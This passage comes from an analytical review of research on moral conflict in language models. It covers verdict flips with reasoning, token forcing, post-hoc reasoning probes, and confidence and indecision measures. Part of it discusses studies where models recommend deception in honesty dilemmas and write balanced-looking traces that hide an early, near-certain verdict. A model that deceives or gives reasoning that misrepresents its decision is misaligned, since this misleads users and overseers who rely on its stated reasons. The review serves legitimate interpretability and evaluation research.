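| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of the flips are probably noise. Depending on the model and mode, the three answers to a scenario disagreed in 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. If the true odds in such a scenario are 2 to 1, a new set of three answers will have the opposite majority about a quarter of the time, so seven such scenarios would produce about two flips even if the mode stayed the same. Chance could therefore explain the one flip each for Claude and Gemini, but the eight for DeepSeek and nine for Qwen are harder to explain that way.

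Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. That may be true, but a model chose from six frameworks and only two verdicts, so the framework could change in more ways. The framework also varied more than the verdict within a single mode, differing among the three answers in 4 to 22 scenarios. By the same rough calculation, chance could produce about six changes of framework in the least stable case.

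A framework label is also only the model's own description of its reasoning. Madur compared the labels with the vocabulary of the reasoning traces, counting words such as "duty" and "outcome". Among traces that contained any of these words, the two matched in at least 90% for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but in only 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The figure for Claude comes from 25 traces, because the other 261 contained none of these words.

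### The 21 disputed scenarios

In instant mode, all five models reached the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios. They disagreed on the other 21:

- the footbridge and loop cases, a case of self-sacrifice, a child against several adults, and a self-driving car;
- animal research, inheritance tax, academic cheating, flag desecration, consensual cannibalism, the sale of body parts, a parent's crimes, and a trade-off drawn from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources;
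- three versions of a story about killing an abuser, one version of an age-based allocation, and one of harm by a professional;
- a friend's fraud and the transplant case, each in one of its two wordings;
- a choice between safety and speed in a race to develop AI.

Disagreement between models is a poor guide to which dilemmas are high-conflict. One wording of the transplant case is on the list in Madur's appendix, but the models agreed about the other wording and about a separate transplant case among the trolley problems. In the discussion, Madur also describes ticking-bomb torture, gene editing, autonomous weapons and predictive policing as disputed, but none of them is on the list.

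The five models form ten pairs, and on the 21 disputed scenarios an average of 5.4 pairs agreed in instant mode. Six pairs agree when the models split 4–1 and four agree when they split 3–2, so the average implies that 15 scenarios split 4–1 and six split 3–2. In thinking mode, the average rose to 6.7 pairs. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, decreased on four and stayed the same on seven.

Madur calls this result only suggestive, for statistical reasons. The test of the increase gave p = 0.026, but it was one of about 20 comparisons and would not remain significant after correction for them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, rose from 0.08 to 0.23. The 95% interval for that rise is −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero.

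Another reason for caution is that Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them in instant mode. Some of those disagreements were presumably chance results that would have disappeared in a second instant-mode run. Agreement on the unanimous scenarios could not rise, and on four of them one model disagreed with the rest after reasoning. Across all the scenarios, alpha barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79.

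The published counts imply that the flips were concentrated in the disputed scenarios, though Madur does not give this breakdown. The five models flipped about 25 verdicts, four of which broke a consensus. Those four are 1% of the 395 verdicts on undisputed scenarios, while the remaining 21 are 20% of the 105 majority verdicts on disputed ones. We would expect this if flips were a marker of conflict, but also if some verdicts were unstable, since an unstable verdict is more likely both to differ from other models' verdicts and to change on a second run.

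A flip rate of 20% is not large, because rearranging the arguments, which should make no difference, seems to change contested verdicts about as often as switching on reasoning does. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested four models with reasoning switched on, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, on 200 dilemmas about which reasonable people could disagree. Swapping the order of the arguments for and against an action changed 13 to 22% of judgements, depending on the model. Presenting the arguments in separate messages instead of together changed 10 to 24%. The dilemmas and models differ from Madur's, so the comparison is only approximate.

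If deliberation corrects hasty answers, it should also make a model's verdicts more consistent, but Madur's evidence for this is mixed. In the ten stories with three versions, reasoning reduced the number with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. But in the ten stories with two wordings, Claude and DeepSeek each gave both wordings the same verdict all ten times in instant mode and only nine times in thinking mode. Some inconsistency may have been reasonable. For example, in instant mode DeepSeek approved of theft by an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days, but not by a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay.

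### Confidence on the switch and the footbridge

Madur's appendix includes one answer from each model to the switch case and one to the footbridge case, with confidence ratings out of 5:

| Model | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permissible, 3 | Not permissible, 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Permissible, 5 | Not permissible, 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible, 5 | Permissible, 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permissible, 5 | Not permissible, 4 |
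| Qwen3.5-397B | Permissible, 4 | Not permissible, 4 |

If the footbridge case caused more conflict, confidence should be lower there. It was lower for two models, the same for two, and higher for Claude. But these are single examples, and the appendix does not list which mode produced them, so they are far too little evidence for a conclusion about conflict.

Madur released confidence and entropy figures for the scenarios but did not analyse them in the paper. A researcher could use them to check whether models were less sure about the 21 disputed scenarios, although how far a model's stated confidence can be trusted is a separate question.

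### Reasoning before or after the decision

Researchers can also ask a model for its verdict and reasons in a single answer and control which comes first. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) did this with dozens of models and 640 versions of the self-driving car dilemma. Another model sorted the stated reasons into consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and deontological types, such as treating everyone as equals.

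Reasoning first changed both the verdicts and the reasons given for them. The share of verdicts for the larger group rose from 64% to 79%, while the lead of consequentialist over deontological reasons fell from 23 percentage points to 5. Because changes in opposite directions cancel out, the share of individual verdicts that changed could be higher than the net rise of 15 percentage points.

The change in verdicts is larger than any flip rate in Madur's table, but part of it may have little to do with morality. A model that always picks option A will save the larger group only half the time. Samway and colleagues found that the models that saved the larger group most often also kept choosing the same group when the options swapped places. Reasoning first may therefore have helped some models compare the groups instead of choosing by letter.

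The two conditions differed in one word of the prompt as well as in the order. When the researchers asked for a decision followed by a "Scratchpad", the models still tended to write the scratchpad first, so the researchers changed the label to "Reasoning" in the decide-first condition.

The reasons a model gave before deciding predicted how often it saved the larger group better than the reasons it gave afterwards. This is consistent with the fact that a verdict can influence the reasons written after it, while those reasons cannot have influenced the verdict. When a model's stated reasons differ between the two conditions, it may therefore be because the model was working towards a verdict in one and justifying a verdict in the other.

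Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with similar standard models that had been told to reason before deciding. In two of these pairs, the same Qwen3 model was run with its reasoning mode on and off. With the mode on, the share of verdicts favouring the larger group rose from 95% to 100% in one pair and from 92% to 94% in the other, so few verdicts could have flipped. The reasons the models gave shifted more, this time towards consequences. The models also wrote out their reasoning with the mode off, so the comparison can't show what either would have answered immediately.

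### Reasoning length in place of response time

Some dilemmas might be harder for a model than others even if reasoning first doesn't change its verdicts. The difference might show in the length of its reasoning traces, which is the stand-in for human response time.

The main evidence for comparing human response times with the length of models' reasoning comes from a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues. According to MIT News, they found that the kinds of problems that take people longest also require the most processing from reasoning models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the figures for DeepSeek-R1 on seven reasoning tasks. The correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across task averages. Models without a reasoning mode show a similar link. *Language models show human-like content effects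 on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that the probabilities of a model's possible answers were closer together on logic problems that people answered more slowly.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that a correlation does not establish a common cause. According to Hu and Wang's summary, they point to models that write long traces for sums as easy as 2 + 2, and to an effort setting that hardly affected accuracy in five of six tasks. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming only that people and models distribute effort similarly, not that the underlying mechanisms are alike. That weaker claim would be enough to use trace length as a marker of conflict, provided that moral conflict is what makes the traces longer.

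Hu and Wang varied the effort setting for two open OpenAI models on six of the tasks. Trace length matched human response times almost equally well at low, medium and high effort. They infer that training determines how much a model writes about each problem and that the setting only imposes an upper limit. However, the setting barely changed trace length, especially in arithmetic, and Hu and Wang acknowledge that a stable match is uninformative when trace length does not change. Their result is more useful as evidence that a higher reasoning setting does not guarantee more reasoning. In Madur's study, Claude could use up to 1,024 reasoning tokens per answer but averaged 33, so its 1% flip rate is little evidence of how longer reasoning would affect its verdicts.

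Average lengths in Madur's table range from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so comparing lengths across providers is also unsafe. There is no reason to think this 80-fold difference reflects an equal difference in how hard the models found the dilemmas. One provider sets a limit on tokens, others offer levels of effort, and others offer only an on–off switch. The fair comparison is between one model's traces for a dilemma and its no-conflict control at the same setting, but Madur's paper reports average lengths for each model, not for each scenario.

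Even within one model, the length of a single trace is a noisy measure. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, asked 120 people and seven reasoning models which of two explanations best connected the beginning and end of a short story. People took longer to answer longer items, so Arthur controlled for item length. Across the 160 items, the resulting correlations between trace length and people's response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. For one of the smaller models, averaging over 25 runs instead of one raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, also showed a correlation of 0.20 when Arthur told it to think step by step.

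All of these tasks have correct answers, unlike moral dilemmas. The closest comparison to a moral dilemma is the content moderation task in Davidson (2025), *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*. 1,854 people and six reasoning models chose which of two invented social media posts more clearly broke a hate speech policy. Davidson made some choices harder by putting the same slur, or no slur, in both posts. People took about 31% longer on these pairs, and the models' reasoning traces were between 51% and 306% longer.

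For individual decisions, trace length and response time correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Trace length might therefore help identify which kinds of dilemma are hard, but it would be a poor guide to whether a model was conflicted about a particular answer.

A longer reasoning trace doesn't have to come from weighty considerations on both sides. People took about 69% longer to choose which post to remove when neither contained a slur than when one contained a racist slur and the other had none, and the models also wrote much longer traces. Without a slur in either post, there was less reason to remove either one, but also no obvious difference on which to base the choice.

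## Changes of verdict partway through reasoning

A reversal is a change in the verdict that a model would give if it had to answer at that point in its reasoning. A difference between a model's verdicts in instant mode and thinking mode doesn't show when the verdict changed, or even whether it changed during the reasoning, so researchers have to look inside a single reasoning trace. The wording of the trace alone is a poor guide to reversals. Traces often contain phrases such as "but wait", but a model can write one, raise an objection and carry on towards the same verdict. It can also change its verdict without writing anything of the kind.

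### Forcing an answer at every sentence

Token forcing detects reversals more directly:

1. The model writes a complete reasoning trace, and the researcher splits it into sentences.
2. The researcher gives the model the prompt and the first sentence of the trace, followed by words that call for an immediate answer, such as "Therefore, the better option here is".
3. The researcher reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. The more probable option is the forced verdict at that point.
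4. The researcher repeats steps 2 and 3 with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

The forced answers never become part of the trace, so measuring the verdict doesn't affect the reasoning. Together they show how the verdict developed, much as the path of a person's mouse pointer does on the way to an answer.

Suppose a model writes ten sentences about the footbridge case (the sentences and probabilities are invented):

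| | Sentence | Probability of pushing | Forced verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The man on the bridge is not to blame for any of this. | 30% | Refuse |
| 2 | Pushing him would use his body as a tool. | 20% | Refuse |
| 3 | If I do nothing, five people die. | 60% | Push |
| 4 | Each of them has as much to lose as he does. | 70% | Push |
| 5 | He has not agreed to die for them. | 45% | Refuse |
| 6 | They have not agreed to die for him. | 60% | Push |
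| 7 | One death is better than five. | 80% | Push |
| 8 | But wait, a ban on killing protects everyone. | 75% | Push |
| 9 | Here, keeping to it would cost four more lives than breaking it. | 85% | Push |
| 10 | Pushing him is the better option. | 97% | Push |

A *segment* is a run of consecutive sentences with the same forced verdict. This trace has four segments (sentences 1–2, 3–4, 5 and 6–10), and so three reversals. The model *discovers* its final verdict at sentence 3, where the forced verdict first matches it, and *converges* at sentence 6, after which the forced verdict stays the same. The only "but wait" is in sentence 8, so none of the three reversals coincides with one.

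Reversals are a rather crude measure, because a forced verdict has only two values. The 15-point rise at sentence 6 counts as a reversal, but the 20-point rise at sentence 7 does not. A forced verdict may also depend too much on what the model has just written. After a sentence in favour of pushing, the words "Therefore, the better option here is" tend to lead to pushing, even if the model would reject pushing at the end of its reasoning. A trace that lists the arguments for one option and then those for the other could therefore produce reversals simply because of that order.

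### Honesty at a price

*Think Before You Lie*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities, uses token forcing to study choices between honesty and deception. In one dilemma, a manager praises the reader for a teammate's analysis. The reader can accept the praise or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. In another, a competitive gamer finds a bug and can either use it to win a match or report it and lose, with prize money in the same range at stake. Changing the sum changes the cost of honesty without altering the rest of the story.

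The team tested Gemini 3 Flash and six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They told the open models to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences before answering, or gave them no target length.

When the open models had to answer at once, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and their probability of honesty tended to fall as the cost of honesty rose. Reasoning before answering made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but its reasoning level made almost no difference. People seem to do the opposite. The paper cites experiments by Capraro and colleagues in which time pressure made people *more* honest. If these models have a quick response that reasoning revises, that response is less honest than the revised one.

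To see what happened within the traces, the researchers selected cases in which the immediate answer and the reasoned answer differed. They balanced the sample so that half of the traces had moved from deception to honesty and half from honesty to deception. They then forced an answer at every sentence boundary and found several differences:

- When the model ended up honest, its honest segments were longer than its deceptive segments were when it ended up deceptive. Segments for the verdict it abandoned were short in both cases, with no significant difference between them.
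- Traces that ended in deception contained more reversals.
- Models discovered an honest final verdict earlier than a deceptive one, and converged on it earlier.
- Whichever verdict they reached, models converged on it long before they stopped reasoning.

Honest segments also tended to be longer later in the trace. The rank correlation between a segment's length and its position in the trace averaged 0.77 for honest segments and 0.57 for deceptive ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that every segment was longer than the one before.

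Some of these changes of verdict came from the prompt rather than the reasoning. When the researchers forced an answer after the instruction to reason but before the first sentence of reasoning, the model had often already moved from its immediate answer to its final, honest verdict. The order of the options may explain another part of the difference between immediate and final answers, since the models tended to favour the last option listed and reasoning reduced that tendency.

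The segment analysis also leaves out any traces in which the model reversed its verdict twice and returned to its immediate answer, so it can't show how common reversals are in general. It also can't show how often they go in each direction, because the researchers fixed that proportion.

### Why deceptive verdicts change more easily

The team suggests that honest answers occupy a large, stable region of the model's internal activations, while deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions. Reasoning shifts the activations, so a model that starts in a deceptive region is likely to leave it. On this account, a model can reverse its answer without finding a better argument.

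As evidence, they showed that deceptive answers flipped more often than honest ones when they reworded the dilemma, sampled a new trace or added a little random noise to the activations during reasoning. The result for new traces is much weaker evidence than it looks, because deceptive answers would flip more often simply because they are rarer. Suppose a model is honest in 800 of 1,000 scenarios the first time and deceptive in 200. If the second set of traces comes from the same model under the same settings, about as many answers should change from honest to deceptive as from deceptive to honest. If 60 answers change each way, 7.5% of the honest answers flip and 30% of the deceptive ones do, a fourfold difference that comes entirely from the 800 to 200 split.

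A more direct test gave mixed results. The researchers moved step by step from the activations at the end of one trace to those at the end of another with the same verdict, and checked whether the probability of that verdict stayed above 50%. In Olmo 3 7B, it did for every pair of honest traces but only half of the deceptive pairs, as we would expect if deceptive regions have gaps between them. But in Gemma 3 4B, it stayed above 50% for every pair of either kind, and a small difference appeared only when the researchers added a lot of noise. The paper charts the difference in segment lengths for Gemma 3 4B, so gaps between regions probably don't explain that difference.

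The dilemmas also involve a different kind of conflict from the footbridge case. In most of them, the reader must choose between honesty and their own money or success, and few people would call a lost raise a weighty moral reason to lie. A reversal there may indicate a conflict between a moral rule and self-interest. A few of the dilemmas, including one about a babysitter, have moral considerations on both sides.

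### Predicting the verdict from the trace

In one dilemma, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to a hungry child whose parents are strict vegetarians. The parents find the wrapper and ask who ate it. Gemma 3 27B wrote a long trace listing the pros and cons of telling the truth, then of claiming to have eaten the sandwich. It mentioned the parents' trust, the risk that the child would be punished, and a job that paid $300 an hour. It then recommended the lie, mainly to protect the child.

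To test whether a reader could have predicted that recommendation, the team gave Gemini 3 Flash traces like this one and asked it to predict the decision, using three different prompts. They cut off each trace just before it revealed the answer, which left 996 words on average. Half of the traces led to honesty and half to deception. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest verdicts but only about 53% of the deceptive ones.

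The paper compares Gemini's 53% accuracy on deceptive traces with chance, but a rater who guessed at random would also have been wrong about half of the honest traces. With 100 traces of each kind, Gemini would predict deception 56 times and be right 53 times (about 95%). It would predict honesty 144 times and be right 97 times (about 67%). The raters could clearly recognise some deceptive traces, but nearly half of the deceptive traces looked like the start of an honest recommendation.

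The models gave their final choices a probability above 0.9. In the traces that misled Gemini, the written arguments gave little indication of the verdict, even though the model stated it with near certainty. The forced answers suggest that the verdict often settles well before the end, so the model may have favoured deception for many sentences while writing a balanced comparison that made the choice look closer than its probabilities did.

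For Qwen and Olmo, the team couldn't find a clean place to cut the traces, so they kept the first 1,000 words, which sometimes included the decision. Gemini then predicted 99% of honest and 81% of deceptive verdicts for Qwen3 30B, and 93% and 73% for Olmo 3 7B. Honest verdicts were again easier to predict, but the size of the difference is hard to judge because some excerpts included the decision.

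### "But wait" in QwQ-32B

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied the wording of reasoning traces on Reddit posts about everyday conflicts. They tested four reasoning models on 1,200 posts, including rewritten ones, with three versions of the instructions. Traces were available for three of the models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B.

QwQ repeatedly went back and forth between alternatives in its traces, using the words "but wait", and it changed its verdicts more often than the other three models. On posts with surface edits, such as an extra sentence about the weather, it flipped 26.9% of its verdicts, while the others flipped between 12.9% and 21.2%. The paper is unclear about whether these figures compare edited posts with the originals or the three versions of the instructions on edited posts. Across all types of edit, QwQ flipped 22.9%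 of its verdicts and the others between 17.2% and 18.7%.

By another measure in the same paper, QwQ was more stable than DeepSeek R1. It gave the same verdict under all three versions of the instructions 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for R1. Reasoning seems to have done little to stabilise verdicts. Agreement across the three versions was 67.8% for Claude without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, it was 58.6% for the standard model, V3, and 61.3% for R1.

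The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for *verification*, which they defined as an attempt by the model to test its own reasoning. They counted a check as strong if it could plausibly have changed the direction of the judgement and weak if it was superficial:

| Model | Strong verification | Weak verification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.5% | 64.1% |
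| QwQ-32B | 14.0% | 72.0% |

In nearly 95% of the QwQ traces with any verification, the verification was simple reconsideration, such as "Wait, am I being too harsh?" Claude more often corrected itself or made the best case for the person it went on to blame.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call QwQ's reasoning performative. They may be right, but they didn't make the model answer partway through its reasoning, so we don't know whether its verdict changed at each "but wait". A model whose verdict did reverse several times might also reach a different final verdict when someone edits the post. Their result is better evidence that frequently voicing reconsideration does not make a verdict robust.

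Research on reasoning outside ethics raises a similar doubt. *Think Before You Lie* cites *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) for the point that apparent "aha" moments in a trace don't necessarily help a model correct itself. A moral dilemma may have no right answer, but if these moments are an unreliable sign of correction in problems that do have one, they are unlikely to be a reliable sign of moral reconsideration.

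### Changes of ethical framework

The reasons in a trace can also change while the verdict stays the same. Someone deciding whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence to prevent harm might appeal first to a duty, then to what a good doctor would do, and finally to costs and benefits, favouring disclosure throughout.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* measures such changes in GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, using 1,200 scenarios from three collections. The prompt split the reasoning into four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, and the theory with the most points counted as dominant.

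The dominant theory changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, depending on the model. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of traces kept the same theory throughout. About 18% of Llama's traces had no change, 17% had one, 43% had two and 23% changed at every step.

These figures probably exaggerate how sharply the reasoning changed. An even division would give each theory 20 points, and the leading theory at each step averaged only 24 to 29. With such narrow leads, a few points can change which theory counts as dominant. The third step may also have caused some changes, because asking a model for multiple perspectives encourages it to compare costs and benefits. All three models moved towards utilitarianism at that step.

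The changes show little sign of coming from confusion. Human annotators judged 94.4% of the transitions they saw to be logically justified, and they gave equally high coherence ratings to traces with and without changes of theory. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, those that reasoned step by step chose the benchmark's answer 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any theory, and 53.4% of the time when the prompt restricted them to one.

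One experiment links switching between moral theories to changes of verdict. The researchers took 20 reasoning traces that kept to one theory and 20 that switched, and challenged each verdict separately with an argument about consequences, an appeal to authority and an emotional appeal. The models changed their judgement in 68.3% of attempts on the consistent traces and 88.3% on the switching ones. The paper gives p = 0.015, but the test treats the 120 attempts as independent when they come from only 40 traces, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Modified positions also counted as changes, and the models themselves reported whether their judgement had changed. Models may be less sure of their verdicts when their traces mix several theories, but this experiment didn't measure verdicts during the reasoning.

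### Verdicts that precede the reasoning

If a model has already settled on a verdict when it starts to reason, its trace may only justify that verdict, however many alternatives it mentions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found signs of this in 58.3% of their traces, where the model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before it had properly considered both parties. The share was 51.2% for Claude and 68.4% for QwQ. The labelling model saw the final verdict along with the trace, which may have made early hints of it easier to notice. But the researchers found an explicit sign of a verdict in the first 15% of the whole text in only 8.9% of traces, because many begin with a long summary of the post.

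A probe can look for a verdict before the model has written anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the activations of five small models at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. They trained probes to predict the answer that the model would give at the end. The score in the table is the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a final answer of "yes" above a random case with a final answer of "no", so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the average change in accuracy over the five models when they reasoned first:

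| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Judge whether a social interaction is acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows logically | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

Three of the four tasks have nothing to do with morality. The social task is the closest to a moral judgement, and on that task the probes could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the first word of reasoning. They must have picked up something about which answer each model was leaning towards, because the models got 11% to 19% of these questions wrong, and a probe that tracked only the correct answer would have failed to predict those mistakes.

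The reasoning often made no difference to the answer. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning trace with an ellipsis in 50 correctly answered cases for each model and task. The answer changed in no more than 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They also steered the models along the probe's direction during reasoning. In most cases, this changed answers much more often than steering along random directions did, and sometimes the model then invented reasons to match the new answer. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible, but when steered, it stated that he is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. However, the steering continued while the model produced its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from pushing it directly towards "yes" or "no".

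These results don't establish that models decide moral dilemmas before reasoning about them. Most of the social questions had clear answers, and a dilemma might be more like the logic task, where the answer formed during the reasoning. The experiment also used ordinary instruction-tuned models. When the researchers repeated it on one reasoning model, they had some success predicting its answers but little success steering them.

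Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a model's commitment to its first answer depends on its confidence. They used the entropy of three small models' immediate answers to measure confidence, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence, and then let the models reason. The tasks covered common sense, physical and social situations, general knowledge and mathematics, but not moral dilemmas. In the main analysis, of Mistral-7B on commonsense questions, low-entropy answers mostly stayed the same after reasoning, whether they were right or wrong, while high-entropy answers changed more often. When the model was confident, it also wrote shorter reasoning traces, said less about why the other options were wrong, and was more likely to argue for its original answer.

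### High-conflict and low-conflict dilemmas

If reversals indicate moral conflict, they should be more common in high-conflict dilemmas than in low-conflict ones. None of these studies makes that comparison, though some of their results are relevant to it.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results are the closest evidence on changes of verdict partway through reasoning. Verdicts agreed across three versions of the instructions 37.9% of the time on posts where traces contained verification under all three, and 76.2% of the time on posts with no verification. Agreement between models fell from 81.7% on posts with little verification to 24.6% on posts with a lot. Models therefore expressed reconsideration in their traces most often on the posts where their verdicts were least stable.

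The researchers argue that whether a model verifies its reasoning depends more on the post than on the model. They report that when one model verified its reasoning about a post, the others did so 85.2% of the time. The significance of this figure depends on how common verification was overall, and the paper gives two different rates. If verification appeared in 45.8% of traces, as in the main text, the models clearly tended to verify on the same posts. If it appeared in 85.6%, as in the appendix, then 85.2% is what we would expect if each model verified independently of the others. This discrepancy doesn't affect the link between verification and disagreement, but that link is based on words in the trace, not on forced verdicts.

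The honesty study has evidence on whether the same dilemmas change different models' verdicts. For each model, the researchers listed the scenarios in which reasoning changed a deceptive answer to an honest one. For each pair of models, they then divided the number of scenarios on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged only 0.17, and they conclude that the changes depend more on each model's peculiarities than on the scenario. But the immediate answer was already honest about 80% of the time, so reasoning could make at most about a fifth of the answers honest. Two unrelated lists that each contained a fifth of the scenarios would have an overlap of about 0.11, and shorter lists would overlap even less. An overlap of 0.17 therefore suggests that the scenario has a small influence.

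Wan and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect more reversals in high-conflict dilemmas if models start with more even choice probabilities there. The even split would cause the reversals, whether or not moral conflict produced it, so a model that was nearly certain about the transplant case might never reverse its verdict.

The honesty dilemmas would make a convenient test because the sum of money already varies. A researcher could count reversals at each sum and compare them with a no-conflict control in which the *lie* costs the raise, so that honesty and self-interest favour the same option. If reversals come from conflict between honesty and self-interest, they should be frequent in the original, rare in the control, and most common at sums where the model is close to undecided. If they come from the layout of the trace, they should be about as common in the control, since the model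 would still list the arguments for and against each option.

This test would be hard to run on many of the strongest models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded OpenAI's o3-mini from their trace analysis because its reasoning is hidden, and companies with closed models often provide only a summary, which may omit a false start or turn several reversals into a single orderly argument. Researchers also can't cut a hidden trace at a sentence boundary and force an answer there, so most of the evidence from token forcing and probes comes from open models, many of them small.

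## Stated confidence, hedging and refusal to choose

Confidence ratings and hedges appear in the answer, so researchers can collect them even when a company hides a model's reasoning and token probabilities. They also look like human doubt, so they are easy to over-interpret.

### Four kinds of answer

At least four different outputs can give the impression that a model is unsure. The answers below are invented replies to the footbridge case:

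| Output | Answer | Gives a verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence rating | "Don't push him. My confidence is 3 out of 10." | Yes |
| Qualified verdict | "I wouldn't push him, though I might if a thousand lives were at stake." | Yes |
| Survey of both sides | "Pushing him would save five people, but it would also use him as a tool. Thoughtful people disagree about this." | No |
| Policy refusal | "I can't advise anyone on whether to kill a person." | No |

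Only the low confidence rating expresses doubt directly. A model that gives a qualified verdict could be certain about both halves of it. A model that surveys both sides might choose the same option 99 times out of 100 if a researcher insisted on an answer. A model that refuses on policy grounds may be responding to little more than the subject of killing, in which case it would also refuse to answer a version in which pushing the man kills five people to save one.

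A scoring rule that treats all four as uncertainty therefore conflates different things. The 2023 survey of 28 models did this on a small scale when it recorded a 50/50 split for questions that produced no valid answer. A model can also survey both sides, decline to choose and rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 in the same response.

Researchers can avoid interpreting free text by including an option for indecision, such as flipping a coin. This makes the answers easy to count, but a model's choice of the coin flip can also have several causes.

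### Why people flip the coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 people could choose to flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient. Both groups answered the same 15 questions:

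| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |
| Forced choice | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |

If the people who flipped the coin had no preference, forcing them to choose should have split their votes evenly and given the more popular patient 77% of the total. If they had the same preferences as everyone else, that patient should have received 89%. The actual figure was 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both hypotheses (p < 0.01), although their test did not account for each person casting 15 votes. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped the coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. Many of them seem to have had a preference they would rather not act on.

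The paper lists several reasons for indecision. The patients may be too similar, neither may seem deserving enough, or both may seem very deserving. Each patient may also have the better claim in some respect, which creates a conflict. A coin flip is a sign of conflict only in this last case.

McElfresh and colleagues turned these reasons into mathematical models. Each option gets a score, and the chance of flipping the coin is:

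$$P(\text{coin}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the score for the coin, and $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores for the two patients. If people flip the coin because the patients are similar, a patient's score is their overall advantage over the other patient. If people flip it because of conflict, the score is the patient's advantage on their weakest attribute, so a patient scores well only if they are at least as good as the other in every respect.

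Suppose that in one pair, patient A is ahead by 0.1 on age and level on drinking. In another pair, A is ahead by 3 on age but behind by 2 on drinking. With $\lambda$ set to 1 in the similarity model and −1 in the conflict model (all these values are invented), the chances of a coin flip are:

| Pair | Similarity model | Conflict model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical patients | 57% | 16% |
| Opposed advantages | 47% | 67% |

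To distinguish between these explanations, we need to know which kinds of pairs led to coin flips, not just the overall rate. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's coin flips were spread fairly evenly across the scenarios, most of which varied only one attribute. Conflict between the patients' claims is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 30%. Some people may have flipped the coin because they firmly believed that age or drinking should not decide who lives, rather than because they were in doubt.

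### Models and the coin

Dickerson and colleagues gave the same kidney scenarios to eight models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Some experiments also included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all of these. Each model went through the series 60 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. It had to reply with one of the three options listed in the prompt: patient A, a coin flip or patient B.

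The models flipped the coin in very few cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people did.

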